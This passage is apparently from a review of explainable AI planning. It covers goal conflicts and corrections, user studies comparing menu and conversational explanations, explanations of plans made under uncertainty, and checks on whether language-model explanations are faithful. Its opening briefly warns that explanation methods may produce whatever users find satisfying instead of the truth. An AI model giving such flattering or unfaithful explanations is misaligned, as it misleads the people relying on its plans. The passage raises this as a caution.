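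The simplest safeguard is to keep the requirement that explanations be true and check every statement against the planner's model before showing it. Methods that learn which explanations people accept need this check most because, as Chakraborti and colleagues warn in their survey, they may otherwise produce whatever users find satisfying. Sreedharan and colleagues add that people are less guarded with a tool when they do not realise it is modelling them, which is a reason to tell them.

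Kumar and colleagues argue that explanations should always be truthful, but they acknowledge that users can still draw wrong conclusions when a program omits facts. The dispatcher who hears only about the bridge has learned nothing false, but still thinks the ring road is open and may send T2 that way on the day the bridge closes.

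## Showing which goals cannot be met together

A dispatcher with an up-to-date map can still have goals that no plan can meet together. Suppose they have promised the butcher meat within 20 minutes and the grocer cereals within 15, and would rather not call in a second driver. A single driver would reach the butcher after 25 minutes if they went to the grocer first, or the grocer after 35 minutes if they went to the butcher first. The dispatcher can meet any two of these three goals, but not all three.

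When no plan meets every goal, the planner helps more by showing which goals conflict and letting the dispatcher choose which to drop. If it reports only that it found no plan, the dispatcher has to guess which goal is causing the problem. If it drops a goal itself, it may drop the wrong one, because it has no information about which customer matters more.

When users can give each goal a numerical value, known algorithms can calculate the best combination without anyone studying which goals conflict. But Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, point out that people often change their minds about a goal once they learn how many others it rules out. They therefore treat planning as a series of attempts. The user picks some goals to insist on, looks at the resulting plan, asks why other goals are missing, and picks again.

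### Conflicts and corrections

A goal conflict is a smallest set of goals that cannot all be achieved in one plan. Take away any one of them and a plan exists for the rest. A minimal correction is a smallest set of goals that the user could give up to make the remaining goals achievable. In symbols, for a set of goals *G*:

- *C* ⊆ *G* is a conflict if no plan achieves all of *C*, but some plan achieves every smaller set within *C*.
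- *R* ⊆ *G* is a minimal correction if some plan achieves *G* \ *R*, but no plan does if the user gives up only part of *R*.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a parent who wants to go shopping (value 1), cook dinner (value 2) and take the children to a sports match (value 3). Cooking and the match both happen in the evening, so the only conflict is {cooking, match}, and there are two minimal corrections, {cooking} and {match}. Giving up cooking leaves shopping and the match, worth 1 + 3 = 4. Giving up the match leaves shopping and cooking, worth 1 + 2 = 3. The parent should therefore choose shopping and the match.

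(The paper prints the conflict as two separate sets, {cooking} and {match}. Read literally, this would mean that the parent could do neither, even with nothing else planned. It is a misprint, since the surrounding text describes a single clash between the two.)

A program can work out the corrections from the conflicts. A set of goals is achievable exactly when it does not contain a whole conflict, so the user has to give up at least one goal from every conflict. A set that shares at least one member with each of several other sets is called a hitting set. The minimal corrections are the hitting sets of the conflicts that contain nothing superfluous:

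corrections(*G*) = minimal hitting sets of conflicts(*G*)

This is trivial with one conflict, so suppose the parent also wants a haircut (value 2). The match lasts from five to seven, the only free appointment is at five, and cooking dinner takes from six to seven. There are now two conflicts, {cooking, match} and {haircut, match}. Giving up the match resolves both, and so does giving up both cooking and the haircut, so the corrections are {match} and {cooking, haircut}. The second contains more goals, but it is still minimal because giving up only one of them would leave a conflict unresolved.

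The best choice has also changed. If the parent gives up the match, they keep shopping, cooking and the haircut, worth 5 in total. If they give up cooking and the haircut, they keep shopping and the match, worth 4. The parent should now give up the match, even though it is the most valuable single goal. Someone who started with the match and fitted other goals around it would miss this. When Eifler and colleagues asked study participants how they had approached the task, 19 per cent of the answers described starting with the most valuable goals.

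The number of conflicts and corrections can grow exponentially with the number of goals. Nineteen goals have 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible subsets, and computing the conflicts among them takes long enough that Fouilhé and colleagues did it before their participants arrived. They could do this because the list of goals was fixed. A dispatcher who adds a goal during the day may have to wait while the program computes the new conflicts.

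### Answering questions with conflicts

Fouilhé and colleagues interviewed future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company and collected six types of question. The table applies them to the original family example.

| Situation | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The parent insists on cooking and the match, so there is no plan | Why is this impossible? | Cooking and the match clash |
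| | How can I make it possible? | Give up cooking or the match |
| The plan includes shopping and the match | Why is cooking missing? | It clashes with the match |
| | What if I insist on cooking? | You would lose the match |
| | Can I cook as well? | No |
| | How can I fit in cooking? | Give up the match |

To answer "Why is cooking missing?", the program ignores conflicts that involve other goals the plan does not achieve, since they make no difference to this plan. If *K* is the set of goals that the plan achieves and *g* is the goal the user asks about, the answer consists of the smallest sets among

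*C* \ {*g*}, for every conflict *C* ⊆ *K* ∪ {*g*}

Here *K* is {shopping, match} and *g* is cooking. The only relevant conflict is {cooking, match}, and removing cooking leaves {match}. If there is no relevant conflict, the user can add *g* without giving anything up. If a conflict contains only *g*, no plan can achieve *g*.

The answer to "Can I cook as well?" is a plain "No" because Fouilhé and colleagues assume that the person asking does not want to give up anything already in the plan. They based this assumption on how human planners answered such questions. But a parent who is willing to skip the match could take "No" to mean that cooking is impossible. Adding "unless you skip the match" would prevent this misunderstanding.

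Conflicts with more than two goals are easier to misread. In the study by Eifler and colleagues, for example, the system might answer that a parent who takes a friend to the sports centre cannot also take a child to the music school and grandma to the supermarket. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2021), which describes an earlier and smaller version of the study, reports that three users were unsure whether achieving one goal in a conflict ruled out just one of the others or all of them. The researchers reply that it rules out all of them. This is true only in the sense that the user cannot have all the others together, because by definition giving up one goal is enough to resolve that conflict. "You can do any two of these three" would be harder to misunderstand.

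The first test of such a tool also showed that users need answers before they have a plan. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) reports this test, in which six planning researchers chose among deliveries and preferences, such as using the same truck for two packages. Almost all began with a selection that no plan could satisfy, but the tool only answered questions about existing plans. Most complained that they could not ask why their selection was impossible. If specialists start this way, lay users probably will too, so the first thing a tool has to explain may be why a selection is impossible.

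Users who are told that goals conflict may still not know why. One participant in the 2021 study wanted to know why so many goals were incompatible with taking grandma shopping. *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations* (2022) addresses such questions by looking for the smallest change to a limit, such as a later deadline, that would remove the conflict.

### Whether conflict explanations lead to better choices

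Eifler and colleagues tested conflict explanations on people recruited online. In each of three tasks, 50 people could ask why a goal was missing or why there was no plan, and 50 could not. Everyone could keep choosing goals and requesting plans for up to 30 minutes. Participants had no personal reason to care how an imaginary family spent its afternoon, so the researchers gave each goal a value and paid a basic £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50 for finding a valuable combination of goals.

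The family task was to get relatives to their activities before closing times. The transport task was to deliver five packages using two trucks with limited fuel. The third task was to plan a Mars rover's observations and data uploads within limits on energy, storage and time. The table shows p-values. Here, the p-value is the probability of a difference in average score at least as large as the observed one if explanations had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

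| Task | Goals | Conflicts | After 9 min | After 18 min | After 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 13 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Transport | 15 | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rover | 14 | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

In the family task, people with explanations did significantly better throughout. In the transport task, both groups improved at a similar rate at first, but those without explanations slowed down sooner, and the difference was significant from 15 minutes on. In the rover task, people with explanations progressed faster early on, but the others caught up and the difference was never significant.

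Eifler and colleagues suggest that the rover task required more experience with the tool. They ran the transport task first and the rover task last, and invited people back. Among people with explanations, those who had done an earlier task did better in the rover task than newcomers. The lead of people with explanations over those without was also larger among returning participants, but still not significant. Experience may well have helped, though people who return may also be keener or more able than those who don't.

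Users rated the explanations equally helpful in all three tasks, at about 6 out of 7, although the explanations gave a clear advantage to the family group but not to the rover group. A company that relied on such ratings could not tell whether its explanations gave users a clear advantage.

The researchers interpret the higher scores as a sign that people understood the task better, but some of the benefit may have come simply from being told which goals could be added. When a user asked why a goal was missing and nothing prevented it, the system replied that the plan could include it as well. Anyone who asked about each missing goal in turn could improve the plan this way without learning how the goals interact. Participants in the 2021 version also rated their confidence about which goals could be met together, and those with explanations were only slightly more confident. To test understanding,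 researchers could take the tool away and ask people to predict which combinations are possible.

### The participants who asked nothing

Eifler and colleagues excluded participants who could ask for explanations but did not. This removed 25 per cent of those using the tool for the first time. They could not apply the same rule to the other group, whose members had no way to ask.

Removing people who asked no questions from only one group can create a difference where none exists. Suppose explanations are useless, and each group has three careful people for every hurried one. Careful people score 80 per cent on average, while hurried people score 60 and never ask questions. The group without explanations averages 75 per cent. In the group with explanations, the researchers remove everyone who asked nothing, which leaves only the careful people and an average of 80, so the explanations appear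 to add five points.

Removing the people who asked nothing seems more likely to exaggerate the benefit of explanations than to understate it, because hurried participants are common in paid online studies. It would understate the benefit if those people were confident puzzle-solvers who did not need help. One participant in the 2021 version avoided questions on purpose, describing themselves as "not a person who would like to ask questions", which is little evidence of their ability.

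Removals were uneven in the 2021 version, which had 20 people per group in each task. Eifler and colleagues removed 11 of the 50 people with explanations, all because they asked no questions, and 2 of the 36 without, because they did not complete the study properly. Nine of the 11 were removed from the transport task. Nobody was removed from the family task, but 14 of the 20 people with explanations in that task had already done the transport task, where the rule had presumably filtered out those who asked no questions. The results of a later task can therefore be biased even if nobody is removed from it.

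The safest remedy is to compare everyone by the group they were originally assigned to, whether or not they used the explanations. This measures the effect of offering explanations, and whether to offer them is what a company decides when it buys the software. The family result may still hold, since the advantage appeared early and lasted, but its size is uncertain. The transport result, which comes from the task with the most first-time users, is more doubtful.

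People who received no explanations also suggested what would have helped them. In about 16 per cent of their answers, they asked for something like conflict explanations, such as which goals could not go together. In 14 per cent, they asked about the rules of the task, for example whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect or whether a child's guitar could stay at the music lesson. A list of conflicts is of limited use to people who do not know these rules, because they cannot tell whether a conflict is real or the planner has missed an obvious solution.

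### Menus compared with conversation

Fouilhé and colleagues asked whether people do better if they can discuss conflicts in their own words. In their system, language models only interpret the user's question and write the answer. A search planner produces the plans, and a separate program computes the conflicts and corrections.

The researchers first tried the system on a few lay users, who often struggled to phrase questions. They asked a narrow range of questions and used the explanations less than intended. The team therefore added another language model that uses the current plan to generate up to three suggested questions, shown as buttons, such as "Why are the music goals not satisfied?"

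The main study had 131 lay participants. Sixty-five used a menu of the six question types and received answers from fixed templates. The other 66 could pick a suggested question or type their own. After a practice task with eight goals, everyone had 15 minutes to plan an afternoon for a parent and two children. The 19 possible activities had 224 conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. The activities were worth 37 points in total. The best achievable plan was worth 27 and left out six activities, including the parent's drink with friends, which was among the most valuable.

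| | Menu | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Found the best plan | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Average time | 14.0 min | 13.9 min |
| Questions per person | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores is not statistically significant. Based on a rough calculation from the averages and their spread, the true difference probably lies between 1.2 points in favour of the menu and 1.8 points in favour of conversation. A large benefit from conversation is therefore unlikely, but a small advantage for either is still possible.

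Participants rated conversation more highly, and the difference was significant on two questions, about whether the explanations helped them improve their plans and made the task easier. These ratings support Fouilhé and colleagues' conclusion that conversation brought a significant subjective improvement. They also see a trend towards an objective improvement, with people reaching good plans in fewer attempts, and elsewhere call their results "evidence of better performance". The data do not support this claim, because the trend over attempts was not significant and there was no difference in progress over time. Fewer attempts could still matter where each new plan takes hours to compute, but this would need its own test.

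The researchers give more weight to their finding that people who asked more questions tended to score higher in the conversation group (r = 0.33, p = 0.007) but not in the menu group (r = −0.16, p = 0.20). They suggest that the benefits of conversation build up as people use it more. But people who take a task seriously may both ask more questions and score higher, even if the answers don't help them. The 2021 study, which used no language model, found correlations of about 0.3 in all three tasks, though they were not significant with only 20 people per task. The pattern may therefore have little to do with conversation.

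The study also kept only people who had used the explanations at least once. Applying this rule to both groups is fairer than applying it to one, but a menu and a chat box may put off different kinds of people. The study had no group without explanations because the team relied on the 2022 result. That result came from a family task with 25 conflicts, and a task with 102 conflicts showed no clear benefit, so it is uncertain whether either version helped people on a task with 224 conflicts.

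### What the suggested questions contributed

In the conversation group, 61.7 per cent of questions came from the suggestion buttons, so most of what the researchers call conversation was people choosing from a short, changing menu. Half of the exchanges ended after one question and one answer. The researchers based the 61.7 per cent figure on 1,679 questions, but 66 people asking 11.4 each would produce only about 750. The larger number may include the practice task.

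One popular suggestion was to ask whether any other goals could be added to the current plan. The system answers this by checking every missing goal at once, while menu users had to ask about each goal separately. This explains much of the difference in the number of questions. People in the conversation group asked an average of 11.4 questions each, which led to an average of 41.7 queries to the program that computes conflicts, almost twice as many as in the menu group.

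A developer could offer the same question, "What else can I add?", as an ordinary button without a language model. One group had suggestions, combined questions and free conversation, and the other had none of these, so the study cannot show which of them made people rate the system as more helpful. A third group with suggested questions and fixed answers would help to separate their effects.

The system may also misunderstand typed questions. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found that the system had correctly identified both the type of question and the goals in 91. Most failures led to an unneeded request for clarification or an answer that did not use the computed conflicts. But typed questions are presumably harder to interpret than suggested ones. If the sample had the same mix as the whole set, about 38 of the 100 were typed, and if all nine failures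 were among those, the system misinterpreted almost a quarter of them. The true figure may be lower. The study used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. The researchers did not measure how often the written answers misreported the conflicts, an error that users would find harder to notice.

### Choosing between menus, suggestions and free conversation

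Studies of other AI systems also give little reason to expect that conversation alone will improve decisions. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), 42 people predicted bicycle rentals with the help of a flawed model. Some could question a language model about it, and others had a fixed list of questions and answers. The conversation group answered 50 per cent of questions about the flawed model correctly, compared with 47 per cent for the other group, and identified 34 per cent of its weak points, compared with 31 per cent. Neither difference was significant, nor was the difference in prediction accuracy. One reason may be that participants made only modest use of either kind of help.

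Conversation may also make people less critical. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a conversational interface with a dashboard of charts in a study of loan decisions with 306 people. Both groups relied too much on the AI's advice, and conversation powered by a language model made this worse. A user of a planning system might similarly accept a fluent "That isn't possible" and stop looking, even though giving up one minor goal would have made it possible.

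Ease of use is a better argument for conversation. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, gave five people with healthcare backgrounds a chat system with suggested prompts and a dashboard, both for explaining a model that predicts heart disease. Most found the chat easier to use, but they trusted the two about equally. When asked what had most influenced the prediction for a particular patient, four of the five answered correctly with the chat. With the dashboard, all five instead named the factor that mattered most across all patients. Five people are too few for firm conclusions, but a user looking at a list of 224 conflicts could make a similar mistake and pick one that is irrelevant to the current plan.

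All three participants the researchers interviewed wanted the chat and the dashboard in one tool. The chat system also had a safeguard that suits planning. Its language model chose which calculation to run, but the program displayed the result through a fixed template, so the model could not alter it.

A menu is probably enough when the goals are few and known in advance. It shows users what they can ask, and its answers can be exact. In the study by Fouilhé and colleagues, the menu's weakness was that it listed every relevant conflict and handled only one goal at a time. Better wording, a button for combined questions and a short answer that expands on request would address both problems.

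Suggested questions help people who do not know what to ask, which seems to include many lay users, but they also influence which questions people ask. People in the conversation group mostly asked whether they could add goals, partly because the system kept offering that question. A user who only follows such suggestions may improve the plan step by step and never ask whether giving up one large goal would make room for several others, as with the match and the haircut. One suggestion should therefore propose a trade, such as "What could I add if I gave up the match?"

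Free conversation is most useful when users want something the developer did not list. In Fouilhé and colleagues' design, a parent can type "never bring kids shopping", and a language model turns this into a new goal that the planner can use. The researchers switched this feature off for the study so that everyone would face the same problem, which means its value to lay users remains untested. Misreading a new goal would also matter more than misreading a question, because every later plan would follow the wrong rule. When a dispatcher types "keep the vans away from the school at home time", the system should restate the rule with the streets and hours it has assumed, and wait for the dispatcher to confirm it before computing any conflicts.

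## Explaining plans made under uncertainty

In the delivery problem, every driving time is fixed. Real driving times vary with traffic, so a good plan can still end with a late truck. To judge such a plan, a dispatcher needs to know what could have happened as well as what did.

### A choice between two routes

Suppose a truck can reach a customer by route A, which always takes 20 minutes, or by route B, which takes 15 minutes nine times in ten and 60 minutes when there is a jam. The expected cost of a route is its average cost, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For B, this is

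0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 60 = 13.5 + 6 = 19.5 minutes

A planner that minimises expected time therefore chooses B, which is half a minute faster on average. But no trip on B takes 19.5 minutes, so the average alone gives the dispatcher little idea of what to expect.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 20 min | 19.5 min |
| Usual time | 20 min | 15 min |
| Longest time | 20 min | 60 min |
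| Arrives within 21 minutes | Always | 9 trips in 10 |
| Hour-long trips in 250 working days | 0 | About 25 |

Over those 250 days, B would save about two hours of driving in total, but about 25 of the trips would each take an hour. If the truck carries unrefrigerated meat, which spoils after 21 minutes, B also ruins one load in ten. The planner doesn't account for this unless the planning model includes the cost of a spoiled load.

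To judge the choice, the dispatcher needs to know both possible times, how often each occurs, and that the planner minimises the average time. It also helps to know how much the choice depends on the estimate of 10 per cent. If the probability of a jam is *p*, B takes 15 + 45*p* minutes on average. This reaches 20 when *p* is one in nine, or about 11 per cent, so a slightly higher estimate would reverse the choice.

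On the day of a jam, the dispatcher will ask why the planner didn't choose A, which would have saved 40 minutes. An honest answer relies only on the information available when the truck left. However, a planner with bad estimates could give the same answer every time. One jam is hardly evidence against the 10 per cent estimate, but five jams in 20 trips would be, since the chance of five or more is only about 4 per cent if the estimate is right. A company should therefore record how often jams occur and let dispatchers see the record.

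### A rule for every situation

Planners that deal with chance usually work with a Markov decision process. This is a planning model in which each action has several possible results, each with a probability. The solution is a policy, π, which gives an action for every state *s*. The expected cost of following the policy from *s* is

*J*(*s*) = cost(*s*, π(*s*)) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, π(*s*)) *J*(*s*′)

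The expected total cost is the cost of the next action plus the expected cost from each state *s*′ that might follow, weighted by that state's probability.

Suppose a sign just before the two routes divide shows whether B is jammed. The best policy is to take B if it is clear and A if it isn't. This takes 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 20 = 15.5 minutes on average, which is better than always taking A or always taking B. But a dispatcher who sees the truck on B on Monday and on A on Tuesday may think the planner is inconsistent, because each day's route shows only half of the rule.

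With two situations, the system can state the whole rule. A larger problem can have hundreds of thousands of situations, so someone has to choose which ones to mention.

### How tree search reaches a decision

For large problems, many planners work out only the next action, and do it by simulating possible futures. The most popular method is Monte Carlo tree search, which Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describe as difficult for users to interpret. It builds a branching record of situations and actions, called a search tree:

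1. The planner starts from the current situation and follows the tree downwards. It chooses an action at each point, and chance determines the result according to the model's probabilities.
2. When it reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, it adds it.
3. It simulates the rest of the task quickly, usually by choosing actions at random, and notes the total cost or reward.
4. It goes back up the path, adding one to the visit count of every situation and action along the way and updating their average values.
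5. It repeats this until time runs out, then takes the action that looks best.

In step 1, the planner has to balance using actions that have done well against trying others. A common rule is to choose the action with the highest score:

average value + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *N* is the number of visits to the situation, *n* is the number of times the planner has tried the action there, and *c* controls how much the search explores. After 100 visits, an action tried 10 times gets a bonus three times as large as one tried 90 times. Promising actions still receive most of the simulations, so the tree grows deeper in some places than in others.

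The method can stop at any time and still return an action, which is useful when a passenger has just requested a ride. But the visit counts and average values it produces are poor explanations.

A high visit count shows only how often the search tried an action, and an average value combines all the planner's objectives into one number. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a character crossing a slippery frozen lake moved left. In the search tree, that action had 363 visits and an average value of −0.733, compared with −0.761 for moving right and −0.789 for moving down. To understand the move, a lay user would need to be told about the holes in the ice.

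The averages are also estimates. If a planner simulated only ten trips on route B, there would be a 35 per cent chance that none had jams, giving an estimate of 15 minutes. There would be a 26 per cent chance that at least two had jams, which would make A look better. Even after 1,000 simulated trips, the planner would wrongly prefer A about 11 per cent of the time. When two options are this close, the honest explanation may be that the planner could hardly tell which was better.

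### Stating the trade-off

Many plans have several aims. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a robot that delivers packages inside a building. Its planner minimises a weighted sum of travel time, collisions and intrusions into private areas, so a user with different priorities might prefer another route.

Their program looks for alternative plans that show what the robot gave up. For each aim, it searches for a plan that does better on that aim by a set amount and as well as possible on the others. It then fills in a template, for example: "I could arrive 5 minutes sooner by taking this route. However, I would expect 0.4 more collisions. I decided not to do that because the time saved is not worth the extra collisions." If no plan does better on an aim, the program reports that the result for that aim is already the best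 possible.

Unlike model restriction, this method doesn't need a foil from the user, so it suits people who don't know what to ask. The developer has to choose how large the required improvement is, because a very small one may produce an alternative almost identical to the plan.

The explanation should also describe quantities in terms that users can picture. For example, "0.4 more collisions" can be written as "about four more collisions in every ten trips". Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the program counts places instead, such as five where the robot does not intrude and two where it intrudes somewhat.

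The method can explain only the aims the developer has listed. If the planner for routes A and B considered only expected time, the program would report that 19.5 minutes was the best possible and would not mention the hour-long trips. If the developer added "number of late deliveries" as an aim, the program would find route A and report that it would reduce late deliveries from one in ten to none but add half a minute to the average trip.

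Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations on 99 people recruited online. Each person received a set of priorities with prices attached, such as $1 for every second of travel, and judged whether each of three robot plans was the best available for those priorities. Everyone saw each plan on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty of them also received explanations with one to three alternative plans.

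The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times higher with explanations (95 per cent confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). This does not mean that people were 3.8 times as likely to be right, although the researchers put it that way in their discussion. Their statistical model implies these chances for a typical participant and question:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's plan was the best for the user | 68% correct | 89% correct |
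| A better plan existed | 44% correct | 75% correct |

Without explanations, people did slightly worse than a coin toss when the robot's priorities differed from theirs. They were just as confident in those cases as in the others. With explanations, confidence rose by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4, which was modest compared with the gain in accuracy.

This is better evidence than a satisfaction rating, because half of the plans were wrong for the user and the study measured whether people noticed. But the explanations included figures for alternative routes, and participants could compare the prices with a calculator. No group received those figures without the robot's reasons, so the figures alone may account for most of the benefit. The participants were also experienced online workers who had a list of prices and had passed a test on using it, whereas a dispatcher would have to decide without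 one how many minutes a dissatisfied customer is worth.

### Explaining only the steps that matter

Explaining every step of a long route would be tedious. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) pick out the critical states, where the choice of action greatly affects the result.

In their example, a robot crosses a map of 25 squares. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. At square 10 it can go east or south. The expected distance still to travel is 5.555 squares from the square to the east, 9.999 from the one to the south and 6.666 from square 10 itself, so the two actions compare as follows:

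- East: 0.9 × 5.555 + 0.1 × 6.666 ≈ 5.67
- South: 0.9 × 9.999 + 0.1 × 6.666 ≈ 9.67

The gap is 4. A state is critical if the gap between its best and worst actions exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, five of the 25 squares are critical.

The program can give two reasons for an action at a critical square. One is that it leads to the shortest route. The other is that it leaves the robot more flexible. The program measures flexibility by counting the options at later critical squares. Going east leaves four options and going south leaves two. Flexibility helps under uncertainty because a robot with more options can change course if something goes wrong.

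This way of selecting states can miss a serious risk. Routes A and B differ by only half a minute on average, so with a threshold of one minute the choice between them would not count as critical. The dispatcher would then get no explanation of a decision that occasionally makes a delivery take an hour. A developer could avoid this by also comparing the worst outcomes.

Chen and colleagues asked 100 people online to rate seven types of explanation for routes on three larger maps. People reported understanding an action better when the explanation included a reason. The "shortest route" reason also raised trust, while the flexibility reason made little difference to it.

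Showing only the critical steps saved reading time, but people said they understood less and trusted the explanation less than when they saw every step. When asked to choose, 57.7 per cent preferred the full list and 26.3 per cent the critical steps. The explanation that combined selection with both reasons did not increase understanding as hoped, though the paper's abstract presents the results more favourably.

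People rated their own understanding in this study. The analysis treated each person's 21 ratings per question as independent, which may overstate the certainty of the results. The maps were small enough for people to read every step, and none of the sample explanations mentioned the chance of a move failing. The study is evidence that people like to see the whole route when it is short, but it didn't test whether they would read 200 steps.

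### Checking simulated futures against a question

*Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) explains the plans of a system that assigns ride requests to shared vehicles while allowing for requests that may come later. Dispatchers often have a specific worry, such as whether a passenger will be late, and the method checks the planner's search tree to find out.

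The dispatcher fills in a question template, and the program turns it into a logical statement about the futures in the tree. "Will the passenger arrive on time?" becomes

AG (estimated arrival ≤ requested arrival + allowed delay)

A means "on every branch" and G means "at every point along it". The program checks the statement throughout the tree and records each violation, including how many minutes late the passenger would be. It then puts the results into an answer template.

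To answer "Why not this other vehicle?", the program first checks whether the alternative would break a firm rule, such as not carrying more passengers than there are seats. If it wouldn't, the program compares the expected delays. The search may have barely explored the alternative, so for "what if" questions the program runs more simulations from that point before answering.

The logical statement alone would be too strict, because one late arrival in 150 simulated futures makes it false. The numbers are therefore the most useful part of the answer. In the researchers' example, a passenger wants to arrive by 5:33 pm. The answer cites about 150 simulated futures, an average delay of 23 minutes with a range of 19 to 27, and four other stops that cause the delay. It ends with a 10 per cent chance of missing the requested time.

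A dispatcher could easily misread this as a prediction that the passenger will be 23 minutes late, but 23 minutes is the average for late arrivals only. If the passenger is on time in the other 90 per cent of futures, the average delay across all futures is about 2.3 minutes. A clearer answer would be: "The passenger should arrive on time nine times in ten. Otherwise they will probably be 19 to 27 minutes late, because the vehicle has four other stops to make first."

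The 10 per cent figure also needs checking. The program calculates it from the situations in the search tree, but the planner simulates promising choices more often than others, so the share of simulated situations in which a passenger is late may differ from the real probability. A developer could run separate simulations that follow only the recommended plan and report how often a passenger is late in those.

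An and colleagues showed 82 people five transport scenarios, each with a map, a picture of the search tree and the written explanations. About 40 per cent of participants knew nothing about tree search. On average, participants rated the written explanations as more understandable, satisfying and complete than the map or the search tree picture, and more helpful for assessing the planner's reliability. The advantage was larger among those without technical knowledge.

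The map gave no reasons except marks showing broken rules, and the tree contained mostly raw numbers, so neither was a demanding comparison. The study also did not test whether people could spot a poor assignment. One participant liked a solution because "it clearly explains that vehicle 3 should be taken over vehicle 1". This shows the explanation persuaded someone, but a well-written explanation of a bad assignment might have done the same.

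The main practical drawback is that experts have to write the templates and logical variables for each kind of problem. Lu and colleagues note that even a small change to the problem can require new templates and variables. A successor, LogiEx, added a language model to interpret questions but kept the logic. Lu and colleagues have since tried having a language model read the search tree directly.

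### Live explanations in a self-driving car

A passenger in an automated car can't study a search tree during a lane change. Goldman, Bustin and colleagues (2025), in *The value of real-time automated explanations in stochastic planning*, generated short notifications from a planner's reasoning while the car was driving. In an online test, 800 people experienced simulated automated drives. Some saw the notifications, and others saw only a changing display like one a car might normally have.

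People who received the explanations reported significantly less misunderstanding. The other results varied between groups of viewers. Reported understanding rose significantly among people who had used driver-assistance features before, and among those who had not but did not distrust them. Trust rose significantly only in a narrower set of people, including those over 60 who had experience with the features and no negative attitude towards them.

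So explanations can reduce confusion without making most people trust the system more. The finding about older, experienced users is weaker evidence, because when researchers compare many subgroups, some are likely to show a difference by chance. With ten independent comparisons and no real effects, for example, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A new study would have to select that group in advance to confirm the result.

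In another experiment, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues tested CEMA, their program that explains a self-driving car's decisions by simulating how events could have gone differently and finding which causes mattered. Its explanations had a more general positive effect on participants' trust, and people rated them as highly as good explanations written by other participants. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) reports that people strongly preferred its causal explanations to those of other systems.

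### When to speak, and how much

An explanation can come all at once or in stages. Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Doing?*, compared the two approaches in a study of 45 car company employees, who sat in a stationary mock-up and made requests to a voice assistant. In one task, the assistant had to find a contact's address, plan the route and add a charging stop if the battery would run low.

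Each participant tried both versions. One acknowledged the request and then stayed silent until it had the full answer. The other reported its planned steps and results every five seconds, then gave a short summary. Both took 26 seconds for shorter tasks and 45 for longer ones. In half of the tasks, participants also had to keep a simulated car in its lane.

People rated the version with updates as faster, although it wasn't. Its average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.19 for shorter tasks and 4.97 for longer ones, compared with 4.10 and 3.62 for the silent version. Trust was about 0.3 points higher on another seven-point scale, a small effect that was just statistically significant (p = 0.042). Reported workload was about 4 points lower out of 100, mainly because people felt less frustrated.

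The assistant followed a script and never made a mistake, so the study can't show whether updates help people catch errors. They might, because a driver who hears the assistant pick the wrong contact could stop it before it plans the route. The study's advice also covers only tasks of up to about a minute, since constant updates over half an hour would probably overwhelm people.

In interviews, participants said they would want a lot of detail at first and less once the assistant had proved reliable. They would still want it to check with them when a request was ambiguous or a mistake would be costly, and many wanted a way to mute it. They disagreed about whether it should talk over music or in front of passengers. These were predictions after a single session, and people might feel differently after a month of use.

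Shortening explanations after a run of successes is risky when bad outcomes are rare. A truck on route B has a 59 per cent chance of avoiding jams five days in a row, and a dispatcher who sees this may well think that the trip always takes 15 minutes. The system can drop the details of the route by then, but it should keep showing "15 minutes, or an hour if there is a jam".

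## Checking explanations written by language models

A large language model can interpret questions that users ask in their own words and write answers to suit those questions, instead of filling in templates written by experts. But its answers can be convincing and wrong, so someone has to check that its explanations are faithful, meaning that they correctly report what the planner computed or what decided its choice.

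How developers can check an explanation depends on what the language model did. In some systems, such as the one in the family-planning study, a separate program makes the plan and the language model only puts the results into words. Developers can compare the explanation with that program's records. In other systems, the language model makes the plan itself and then explains it. Developers can check whether the plan works, but they have no readable record of why the model chose it, and the model's explanation may be wrong.

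### How a question becomes an explanation

Lu and colleagues built a system that explains decisions made by tree search. It has five components:

1. A recorder saves the search tree, including the possible actions, their estimated values and how often the search visited each situation.
2. A language model works out what type of question the user is asking, and which situation, action or path it concerns.
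3. A set of rules, with a person's help, determines whether the saved tree contains enough evidence for an answer.
4. If it doesn't, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant point.
5. The language model writes an explanation based on the question and the evidence.

The researchers tested the system on 21 questions they had written themselves, all about the character crossing the frozen lake. The language model was Llama 3.3. Newer models would probably do better, but the same things can go wrong at each step.

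### Misread questions

The language model identified the right type of question in 18 of the 21 cases, the right situation in 20 and the right path in 19. It identified the action the user was asking about in only 15 (71.4 per cent). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 48 to 89 per cent.

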